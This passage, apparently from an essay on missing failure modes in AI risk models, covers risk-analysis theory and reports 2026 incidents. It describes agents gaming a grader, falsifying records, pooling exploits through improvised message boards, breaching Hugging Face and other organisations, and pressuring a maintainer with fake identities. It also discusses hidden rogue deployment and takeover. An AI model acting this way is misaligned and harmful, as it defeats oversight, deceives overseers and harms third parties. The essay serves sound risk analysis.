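# Near-misses that reveal failure modes missing from an AI risk model

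## What does it mean for a failure mode to be missing from a risk model?

A risk model is a list of the ways a catastrophe could happen, with an estimate of how likely each one is. Each entry is a pathway, a chain of events from a cause to the catastrophe. Nuclear engineers began building large models of this kind in the 1970s, and NASA uses them for human spaceflight. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic has published reports that examine a list of pathways by which its own systems could do catastrophic harm.

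Such a list can contain bad estimates, and it can also leave something out. Omissions are hard to notice because nothing in the list shows that an entry is missing, but a near-miss sometimes reveals one. A near-miss is an incident that could have led to a catastrophe but did not, even if it did some lesser harm. If it happened through a mechanism that no pathway in the list included, the analysts can easily add an entry. It is harder to decide how much to trust the other entries, since the same people produced them with the same methods.

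### Kaplan and Garrick's list

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the usual starting point, reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the set of triplets for scenarios 1 to N. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They also pointed out that each scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The categories should not overlap, or the same event would be counted twice.

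They were writing after the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, had drawn criticism. One criticism was that any written list of scenarios is finite while the real list is infinite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts have not thought of. Garrick, later looking back on the field, ranked incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

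Kaplan and Garrick agreed that a reactor's risk analysis will be incomplete, but not that reactors should therefore go unbuilt. They argued that any alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one option over another. This is logically sound, but it helps in practice only if the analyses omit similar amounts of risk, and a technology with a long operating history probably has fewer undiscovered failure modes than a new one.

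They proposed adding one more row, s with the index N+1, for "other", meaning every scenario not otherwise on the list. They conceded that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it turns a rhetorical question into a quantitative one about what probability the "other" row should have. To answer it, they used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on evidence. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the "other" row, the evidence is always that no such scenario has occurred at any plant in all the years so far, because the analysts would already have given it its own row if it had.

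That last step can cause a problem, as an invented example shows. An analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted failures happen once in ten years or once in a thousand years. The probability of seeing none in eleven years is 33% at the high rate (e to the power −1.1) and 99% at the low rate (e to the power −0.011), so after eleven years without one, the analyst's belief in the high rate drops from 50% to 25%. If instead one unlisted failure happens in those eleven years and the analyst counts it under "other", where it belonged at the time, belief in the high rate rises to 97%. But if the analyst gives the failure its own row and records zero occurrences under "other", belief in the high rate still drops to 25%. The failure does belong in a new row, since it is now listed, but the record no longer shows that the list was incomplete when it happened.

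Kaplan (1997) restated the definition with a small "c", for "complete", after the bracket that closes the set of triplets, to stress that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios. Completeness is an aim, and analysts have no procedure for determining when their list has achieved it.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Doubt about a risk model comes in several forms, which call for different remedies. The nuclear industry calls this sort of modelling probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

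Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form analysts assume is correct, such as how often a certain pump fails or an operator makes a certain mistake. Analysts can use fairly mature methods to express this uncertainty as a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation.

Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. For example, it may be unclear whether cooling in a given accident requires one pump or two. The choice changes the model's logic as well as its numbers. Analysts typically pick one version, state the assumption, and check how much the result changes under the others.

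Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Drouin and colleagues divide it according to whether the analysts know about the omission. Analysts may knowingly leave out earthquakes because the plant has no seismic study yet, or fires started by earthquakes because they believe the contribution is negligible and have limited resources. They may also leave out effects such as ageing and organisational factors because specialists cannot agree how to model them. For a known omission, an analyst can use a bounding calculation to show that the missing item would add little risk even on pessimistic assumptions. This is impossible for an unknown omission, so the guidance relies on other means, such as safety margins.

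Model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty together make up structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the model, including which pathways and dependencies it contains. Its boundary with parameter uncertainty is not sharp. Drouin and colleagues allow that changing a parameter can subtly change the form of the model, and one could even describe an absent pathway as a pathway with a probability of zero. The arithmetic would be the same, but an absent pathway gives colleagues no judgment to question, whereas an analyst who writes down 0.001% has examined the mechanism and judged it unlikely.

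### Sorting an incident

The same difference separates two findings that an incident can produce. An underestimated failure mode is a mechanism that the model contains but rates as too unlikely or too mild. A missing failure mode is a mechanism that no pathway in the model represents. Three questions, which are a working tool and not an established standard, sort one from the other:

1. Was the mechanism in the model?
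2. If so, was its probability or its severity wrong?
3. If not, did anyone outside the modelling team already know of it?

A "yes" to the first question does not by itself show that the model was wrong. A failure with a yearly probability of one in five hundred will happen in some year, and one occurrence is weak evidence that the figure was too low. If the figure was too low, the failure mode was underestimated, and the natural repair is to correct the estimate.

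Most disputes are likely to be about whether the mechanism was in the model at all, because pathways can be broad categories. If a developer's list has an entry called "loss of control", almost any misbehaviour by an AI system falls under it in hindsight. It is more useful to count a mechanism as present only if the analysts included it in the chain of events they wrote down, so that whoever estimated the pathway had to think about it. This stricter test also applies to hidden dependencies. Suppose a model lists two safeguards and treats their failures as independent, and then a single cause disables both. The model contained each safeguard's failure, but if no pathway included the common cause, that cause is a missing failure mode.

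The question about outsiders separates what the team didn't know from what nobody knew. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. *PRA In Design*, by Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, reports an engineering example raised at a November 2009 workshop on early-stage risk assessment, held by NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some past assessments had missed design flaws that other processes found. In such cases the modellers failed to collect knowledge that already existed, so a wider search or an outside review might have closed the gap. If nobody knew of the mechanism, a better search would not have helped, and the case for margins is stronger.

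### What AI risk models contain today

Anthropic's risk reports mostly describe risk with adjectives, where a reactor study would use numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses this difference to distinguish a qualitative risk assessment from a quantitative risk analysis. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) first set out evidence about the model's general capabilities and propensities, then stated how much reassurance it had about each of several potential pathways to harm. The general evidence gave strong reassurance against pathways that require long, reliable execution while evading detection, but less against harm from a one-off action. Such evidence also bears on unlisted pathways that make the same demands on the model. It gives the least reassurance about an unlisted mechanism that needs only one careless or hostile act.

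Anthropic's February 2026 report assessed eight pathways. Several concern AI research, where a model might quietly withhold effort on safety work, sabotage particular projects, plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of its successors. Others are escape from the company's control, a hidden deployment inside the company, and sabotage at other AI developers or within major governments. The report also allows for causes outside this list, in a section headed "Other pathways".

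In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic makes that place more formal by dividing the expected harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) into harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. It rates the harm through other pathways as low. This category matches Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, except that it has a verbal rating instead of a probability. The rating has less support than they had in mind, because it rests largely on Anthropic's own effort to think of further pathways, whereas a reactor analyst could point to years of operation at many plants.

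The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the overall rating for misalignment rose in the same edition from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, but said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. So the company lowered its confidence after incidents, but because the rating is a single overall label, a reader cannot work out how much of the change comes from the eight pathways and how much from causes outside them.

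METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's February argument about AI systems taking over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the argument overlooks a substantial speed-up of research before full automation. On METR's reading, an incident involving such a speed-up would have involved a failure mode that was missing from the argument but already known to people outside the team that wrote it.

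METR's own Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is organised around ability, motive and oversight rather than a list of routes to harm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the organisation studied the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. This approach can cover routes nobody foresaw, because they still need agents that are able and inclined to take them. But it covers only the outcome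 under study, so a catastrophe that involves no rogue deployment needs a separate analysis.

The closest AI counterpart to a reactor study is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It starts with a chosen set of risk scenarios and uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to help estimate the risk of each without AI. It then estimates how AI changes each risk factor, using indicators such as scores on hacking benchmarks. Human experts and language models both supply estimates. Each scenario becomes part of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with conditional probabilities between them, and random samples from the network give a range for the result. The paper examines the uncertainty in total risk and how much each factor contributes to it. But sampling can vary only the quantities in the network. Allowing for unlisted attacks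 would require a separate variable, and no catalogue of known tactics could supply its probability.

### A model with three pathways

A small invented example helps show how a near-miss affects a risk model. Suppose an AI developer lists three pathways to a catastrophe, with yearly probabilities of 0.2% for pathway A, 0.2% for pathway B and 0.1% for pathway C. The known risk, which is the probability of catastrophe from listed pathways, is their sum, 0.5% a year. (Adding them assumes that no two happen in the same year. If they are independent, the exact figure is 0.499%, which makes no practical difference.) The developer's risk limit, which is the highest total yearly probability of catastrophe that the decision-maker will accept, is 1%.

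The limit applies to the total risk, which includes causes that nobody has listed. The completeness factor is the known risk divided by the total risk. If the known risk is 0.5%, the developer stays within the limit as long as unlisted causes add no more than another 0.5%, which means a completeness factor of at least one half. A developer who compares only the known 0.5% with the limit has assumed a completeness factor of one, perhaps without noticing. The developer could instead state a reserve, an amount of probability set aside for unlisted failure modes, and use the historical record to decide how large it should be.

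Suppose an incident happens but stops short of catastrophe. If it followed pathway B, the analysts can ask whether 0.2% was too low. They might double it, which would bring the known risk to 0.7%, still within the limit. But if the incident came about through a mechanism, D, that appears in none of the three pathways, the analysts have no estimate for D to correct. The model still gives 0.5% until they change the list of pathways.

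## Which recent AI incidents exposed something the risk models had left out?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They compromised part of its production systems, but the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, so the incident counts as a near-miss. It may also be a real counterpart to mechanism D, the invented failure that appeared in none of the developer's three pathways. Most of what went wrong was familiar, though, so each part needs to be examined separately to see whether it was new.

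The main accounts all appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, who had worked on OpenAI's premises, published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

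From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, one that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

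METR reconstructed the agents' goals from the reasoning that models of this kind write out before they act. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to derive the flag for any task. But they had also read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would inspect the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they started looking for ways to fool the grader, in projects that came to involve hundreds of agents. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

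The projects were roughly organised. One agent took over the notes of another that had the same task and a smaller budget, then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks and could mainly benefit others, and "recruiters" pressed agents with little budget left to volunteer for these experiments. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It adds that the group never found a general way past the grader, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

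The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents were looking for records of other test runs stored there that might show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, once there was a way into the company's systems, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. A few agents read the board and declined.

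OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

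### Two months of earlier signs

There had been message boards before the one of 8 July. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block access. An internal team saw the messages and the internet access around that time.

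On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responding staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised the improvised message board, but advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI investigated and found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. On 5 and 6 July, it blocked the routes it knew about and replaced the service, which also erased the board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents set up a new board by a different method.

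OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating in May and again in June. But the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary of the technical report. Evidently, people inside a company can know about a mechanism that the company still fails to take into account when it acts. The July repairs treated the problem as a vulnerable service. They closed the vulnerability but left the agents just as ready to use any other channel.

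### Sorting the ingredients

The three questions for sorting an incident require a risk model to check against. The closest thing to one here is the set of threats that OpenAI says it designed its test environment's controls to address. These included uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network activity.

Risk models already included reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI cites its own work from a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. But OpenAI underestimated how far agents would go. Most of the reward hacks it sees are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. The attack on Hugging Face went further, whether the agents were trying to steal solutions, as described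 in the technical report, or mainly wanted to understand the grader, as METR thinks.

The same is true of impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that the intended weakness cannot be exploited in 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. It had long known that some tasks are faulty, and it tries to repair those it uses in training. In July, such tasks gave persistent agents a reason to search for another way to pass, a risk that is easy to miss because a faulty task seems only to waste computing time.

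The previously unknown software flaws that let agents reach the internet belong in this group too. Security engineers routinely assume that complex software contains flaws nobody has found. OpenAI had listed uncontrolled outside traffic as a threat and had tested its isolation, but it trusted that isolation too much.

Cooperation between separate runs is harder to place among the three threats that OpenAI names, because all of them concern a run's dealings with the outside world, not with other runs. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but it seems to have assumed that isolation would hold, with no pathway describing what would follow if it failed. Many runs shared a single login to the package service by design, and METR understands that the service was never built to stop its users from communicating. An engineer who regarded cooperation between runs as a threat would probably not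 have set things up that way.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on that assumption. Suppose a break-in requires four discoveries, and any one agent has a 1% chance of making each of them. An agent working alone has a 0.01⁴ chance of succeeding, or one in a hundred million. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 83,000. If the same agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or more than 99.999%, so the break-in is almost certain. The real effect would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. Even so, an analyst who measured a single agent's ability perfectly but assumed the agents were isolated could underestimate the chance of a break-in by a factor of tens of thousands.

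Outsiders had described the general danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) named collusion as a failure mode more than a year before the incident. It gave markets and steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking content) as the main settings, and proposed research on how collusion would affect safety protocols. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises that paper's taxonomy, whose seven risk factors include selection pressures and "emergent agency". It highlights the paper's warning that coordinating systems can evade simple oversight by communicating covertly, and describes another taxonomy in which harmful coordination can emerge even when every system follows its own local rules.

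METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came even closer when it warned about minimal rogue deployments inside AI companies, a description that fits the July board fairly well. But METR had not worked from a list of routes to harm, so it could give that warning without knowing how such a group of agents would form.

OpenAI's working model therefore left out cooperation between runs, although it was known elsewhere, at least as a category. A wider literature search would have turned up the word "collusion", but it might not have led anyone to ask whether test runs with unrelated tasks could find one another through a package service, which is what the designers needed to ask.

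The agents also took instructions from one another. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one proceeded. A risk model that counts each agent's restraint as a separate safeguard would put the chance of hundreds of these safeguards failing at once near zero. In this incident, a single message board was a common cause of failure, and most of the agents on it abandoned their restraint within a day.

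The way training strengthened this behaviour is probably the best candidate for something the risk models had left out. OpenAI trains some agents to collaborate through an official tool. When it reviewed old training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels, and it concluded that training had then reinforced the habit. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious forms, such as passing data between agents, rose sharply. The agents that built the July board came from a model trained while the earlier board was in use.

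The risk models seem to have left out a feedback loop in which an unnoticed breach during training makes the next breach more likely, in every copy of the model at once. Specialists already knew that training strengthens whatever it rewards, and the 2025 taxonomy includes the closely related "selection pressures". The evidence for this loop is still thin and comes only from OpenAI's review of its own training data. The rising rates in that review are consistent with reinforcement but do not show how much reinforcement contributed to the July attack.

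The warnings that reached some staff led to no decision. Nuclear risk models are known to omit organisational factors of this kind. If OpenAI's model also left them out, the gap was significant, since OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier, produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods, and the messages that drew other agents away from their goals. If that is right, the incident should only slightly change risk estimates for ordinary use of the models.

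OpenAI has some evidence for this. The production versions of its models run with instructions and safeguards that the tests lacked. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the production set-up reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results concern defences that were absent in July. The second may also overstate how well monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had since improved its monitors with hindsight.

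The word "rare" is harder to defend for the research environment where the attack took place. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the internal model was trained partly to be persistent, and agents had been improvising message boards since May. The three conditions were also linked. METR describes a chain in which an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat, and the search leads it to the shared service and the board. If three independent conditions each hold in 10% of runs, all three coincide in 0.1% of runs. But if the first holds in 10% of runs and makes the second happen half the time, and the two together make the third happen half the time, all three coincide in 2.5% of runs, or 25 times as often. There were also tens of thousands of runs, and it takes only one agent to start a board.

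OpenAI does not consistently treat the incident as an outlier either. In the same technical report, it tells other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by the attention of individual attackers. In the summary, it calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. These positions are compatible if the circumstances were unusual but the abilities they revealed were general. In that case, however, the unusual circumstances are a poor reason for leaving the other estimates unchanged.

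Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal account published that week. She listed five things she had been wrong about when she began:

- She had expected a few agents that broke out separately, or one agent with helpers, and found about 1,200 separate ones.
- She had thought the reported "notes" might be a misunderstanding, and found several working communication channels.
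- She had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, when they already had a way to derive them.
- She had not foreseen that agents would sacrifice their own tasks to help others.
- She had never before seen agents make sophisticated efforts to falsify the record of what they had done.

These five items are useful evidence about what a specialist's model lacked, but some are stronger evidence than others. Cotra started with little more than OpenAI's first short announcement, and the mistake about the agents' aims was a wrong guess about one event. The scale of the incident and the falsified records look like more severe forms of known dangers. The communication channels and the sacrifices come closest to revealing a missing mechanism, since a model built around single agents pursuing their own rewards would not predict them.

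Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. Compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, she felt that it was more than halfway to a full takeover by AI systems, though this was an impression with no scale behind it. She also thought that within another six months, agents would probably be capable of setting up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company. That would be the first step of a takeover, and she considers it plausible that the hidden group would then gain control of the company and later of more. She argues more specifically that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader and made little effort to hide from people, although they could easily have hidden if their aim had been different. This is a reason to expect the next such event to be harder to see, even for readers who reject her estimate.

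### Limits of the independent investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it left out the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It also left out the training runs of May. The team agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The answers would show whether the behaviour was an outlier or came from a general mechanism. On whether there was a broader pattern, METR reports only that several researchers it spoke to described a general tendency in these models to create improvised message boards since at least May.

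The team could not run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so the team had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. It could not rule out that they had sometimes misled it deliberately. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of commands, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

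OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

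These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a direct copy of the board, which METR estimates contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The descriptions of motives and teamwork depend more on what the reading agents selected. OpenAI is the only source on the role of training.

### Two other incidents that summer

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. In response, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The search covered 141,006 runs (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*). The tests were supposed to take place in fictional, isolated environments, but a "configuration error" had connected the models to the open internet (bne IntelliNews, 2026, *Anthropic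 says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*).

This was mainly the failure of a safeguard already in the risk model. Anthropic had intended to isolate the tests, but a setup mistake removed the isolation. A nuclear analyst would treat the frequency of such mistakes as a parameter, and the fact that three organisations were affected is a reason to raise the estimate.

Paganini notes that the three AI models involved behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. If a risk model counts an AI system's restraint as a second safeguard behind isolation, its estimate for one system may not hold for another. This is again an error in an estimate, since the risk model already includes the safeguard.

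The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models without such isolation. Its *Incident Report* explains that the conditions are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

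*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Seven models took part, but 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI considered the attempt on the open-source project the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

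AISI suggested five factors that may have contributed. According to Out-Law, these included disabled safeguards, deliberate internet access, and a lack of instructions about what the agents must not do online. Under those conditions, the incident provides little evidence of whether the usual safeguards work.

The "novel" behaviours that Dunton reports in AISI's models can come from a mechanism that is already on the list. METR's May report had already documented agents that deliberately defied their users. Deceiving a stranger to finish a task extends that pattern to a new victim, which makes it an underestimated failure mode. METR also notes, citing AISI's report, that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. If the mechanism behind the July attack was present in those incidents too, OpenAI's particular training runs cannot fully explain it.

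All three incidents began in hacking tests run with reduced safeguards or a broken barrier, a setting that risk models may have underweighted. The eight pathways in Anthropic's February report include escape from the company's control, which could begin in a test, but none is named for testing. The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because people would expect to find hacking in hacking tests, and Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A comparable search of ordinary research and office use would show whether the tests are unusually dangerous or have just been examined more closely.

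## Why can updating the existing estimates not capture what was learned?

OpenAI's risk model seems to have included no pathway for cooperation between separate test runs, so after the July attack OpenAI had no estimate of that danger to update. Analysts normally update their estimates after an incident using Bayes' theorem, which shifts probability among possibilities already on a list. If the incident comes from outside the list, either the calculation fails or the analyst attributes the incident to the wrong pathway. Philosophers and economists have worked out rules for adding a possibility partway through, but the best known would leave the invented developer's old estimates almost unchanged.

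### Conditioning on a closed list

A list of possibilities is closed if the analyst treats it as complete, so that its probabilities sum to 100%. The hypothetical developer's list is closed. It has four possibilities for any year: a catastrophe through pathway A (0.2%), B (0.2%) or C (0.1%), or no catastrophe (99.5%).

A near-miss through the unlisted mechanism D is recorded as "none", because no catastrophe happened. If the analyst records only that, the year counts as another safe one, and updating by Bayes' theorem will, if anything, very slightly lower the estimates for A, B and C. To avoid treating a narrow escape as reassuring evidence, the analyst needs a model that also covers incidents short of catastrophe.

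Suppose the analyst builds one. It contains two hypotheses about the developer's safeguards: that they are strong (80% probable) or weak (20%). A serious incident through pathway B has a 2% chance of happening in a given year if the safeguards are strong and a 10% chance if they are weak. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the probability of the evidence summed over all the hypotheses. If an incident occurs through B, the numerator for "weak" is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, and P(E) is 0.020 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.036. The probability that the safeguards are weak rises from 20% to 56%.

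If the incident comes through D, its probability is zero whether the safeguards are strong or weak, because neither hypothesis allows for it. The numerator is 0 × 0.20 = 0 and P(E) is 0 + 0 = 0, so the updated probability is 0/0, which is undefined. The analyst can't conclude from this that the 20% should stay unchanged, because the calculation can't test it.

Even a tiny probability for D would have prevented this. Suppose the analyst had written D down and thought it 99% likely that such incidents happen in one year out of a thousand, and 1% likely that they happen in one year out of ten. A single incident would raise the probability of the higher rate from 1% to about 50%. Bayes' theorem therefore works well for a failure mode that the analyst underestimated, but only if somebody had already thought of it.

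### Filing the incident under the nearest pathway

Analysts will seldom meet a division by zero in practice, because they can describe the incident loosely enough to fit a pathway already in the model. Suppose pathway B is a single agent breaking out of its test environment, and D is a group of agents breaking out by pooling what they find. If analysts record the incident as "agents broke out of a test", it fits B. D is not in the model, so updating cannot raise its probability, and the incident is attributed entirely to B.

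The error may not show in the total. If the analyst raises B from 0.2% to 0.5%, the known risk becomes 0.8%, the same as if the analyst had left B alone and added D at 0.3%. A decision-maker who compares only the total with the 1% limit would see no difference between the two models.

The difference appears when the developer makes a repair. Suppose better isolation of single agents would cut pathway B by 90% and leave D unchanged. In the model with the inflated B, this repair lowers B from 0.5% to 0.05% and the total to 0.35%. If the extra risk really comes from D, B falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, D stays at 0.3%, and the total is 0.62%. The developer would believe the repair had cut the total risk by more than half, but the actual reduction would be less than a quarter.

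OpenAI made a similar mistake in early July, when it replaced the vulnerable package service and the agents soon set up another board.

### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious remedy is to add an entry to the list for "something not on the list", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row is an engineering version. Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, included a catch-all among the hypotheses scientists weigh, to cover theories nobody has proposed yet.

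Adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list allows an unforeseen incident to have a probability above zero. But Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody knows it for the catch-all. In principle, it is an average over every unlisted mechanism, weighted by how plausible each one is, so calculating it would require knowing the mechanisms the analyst could not list. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, argued that to do this for scientific theories, one would have to predict the future history of science.

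The probability of an observation under the catch-all, the hypothesis that something is missing from the list, can determine whether the analyst's estimate rises or falls. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% probability that something is missing, and an odd test result has a 10% chance of occurring if the list is complete. If the result has a 1% chance under the catch-all, the probability that something is missing falls to about 0.5%. If it has a 90% chance, the probability rises to about 32%. The analyst has no good grounds for choosing between 1% and 90%, and so can't tell whether the result should raise or lower the estimate.

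Kaplan and Garrick avoided part of this difficulty by asking only how often "other" accidents happen, which requires a rate but no description of the accidents. However, most evidence about AI systems consists of test scores, transcripts and partial failures rather than accident counts. A rate of unlisted accidents alone doesn't give the probability of a particular test score, transcript or partial failure.

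A clear-cut near-miss is an exception, but not a very helpful one. If none of the listed mechanisms could have produced the incident but something in the catch-all could have, the catch-all's probability rises to 100% whatever the missing number is. The analyst then knows that the list was incomplete, but still has no probability for D. The update also leaves open whether the estimates for A, B and C were sound, because they may describe real dangers as well after D is discovered as they did before. A risk model differs in this way from a set of rival scientific theories, of which at most one can be true.

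### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory About Old Evidence*, accept that the catch-all has no definite numbers and propose a method built around that fact, called open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all with a set of possible probability assignments. One version keeps its probability in the equations as an unknown symbol. Another gives it no probability and makes every other probability conditional on the true hypothesis being on the current list.

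On the second reading, the developer's 0.5% assumes that nothing outside the list happens. The near-miss shows that this assumption is false, but the 0.5% could still be correct for cases where it holds.

When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. This requires a rule in addition to Bayes' theorem, and the one they propose preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses. The analyst can then ask how probable the evidence already on file was under the new hypothesis. In OpenAI's case, the notes that agents left for one another in May and the security alert of 27 June became evidence about cooperation between runs once that danger had been identified.

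The team should not count the near-miss twice. If it chooses 0.3% for pathway D with the incident already in mind, it should not then raise that estimate because of the incident.

### Reverse Bayesianism

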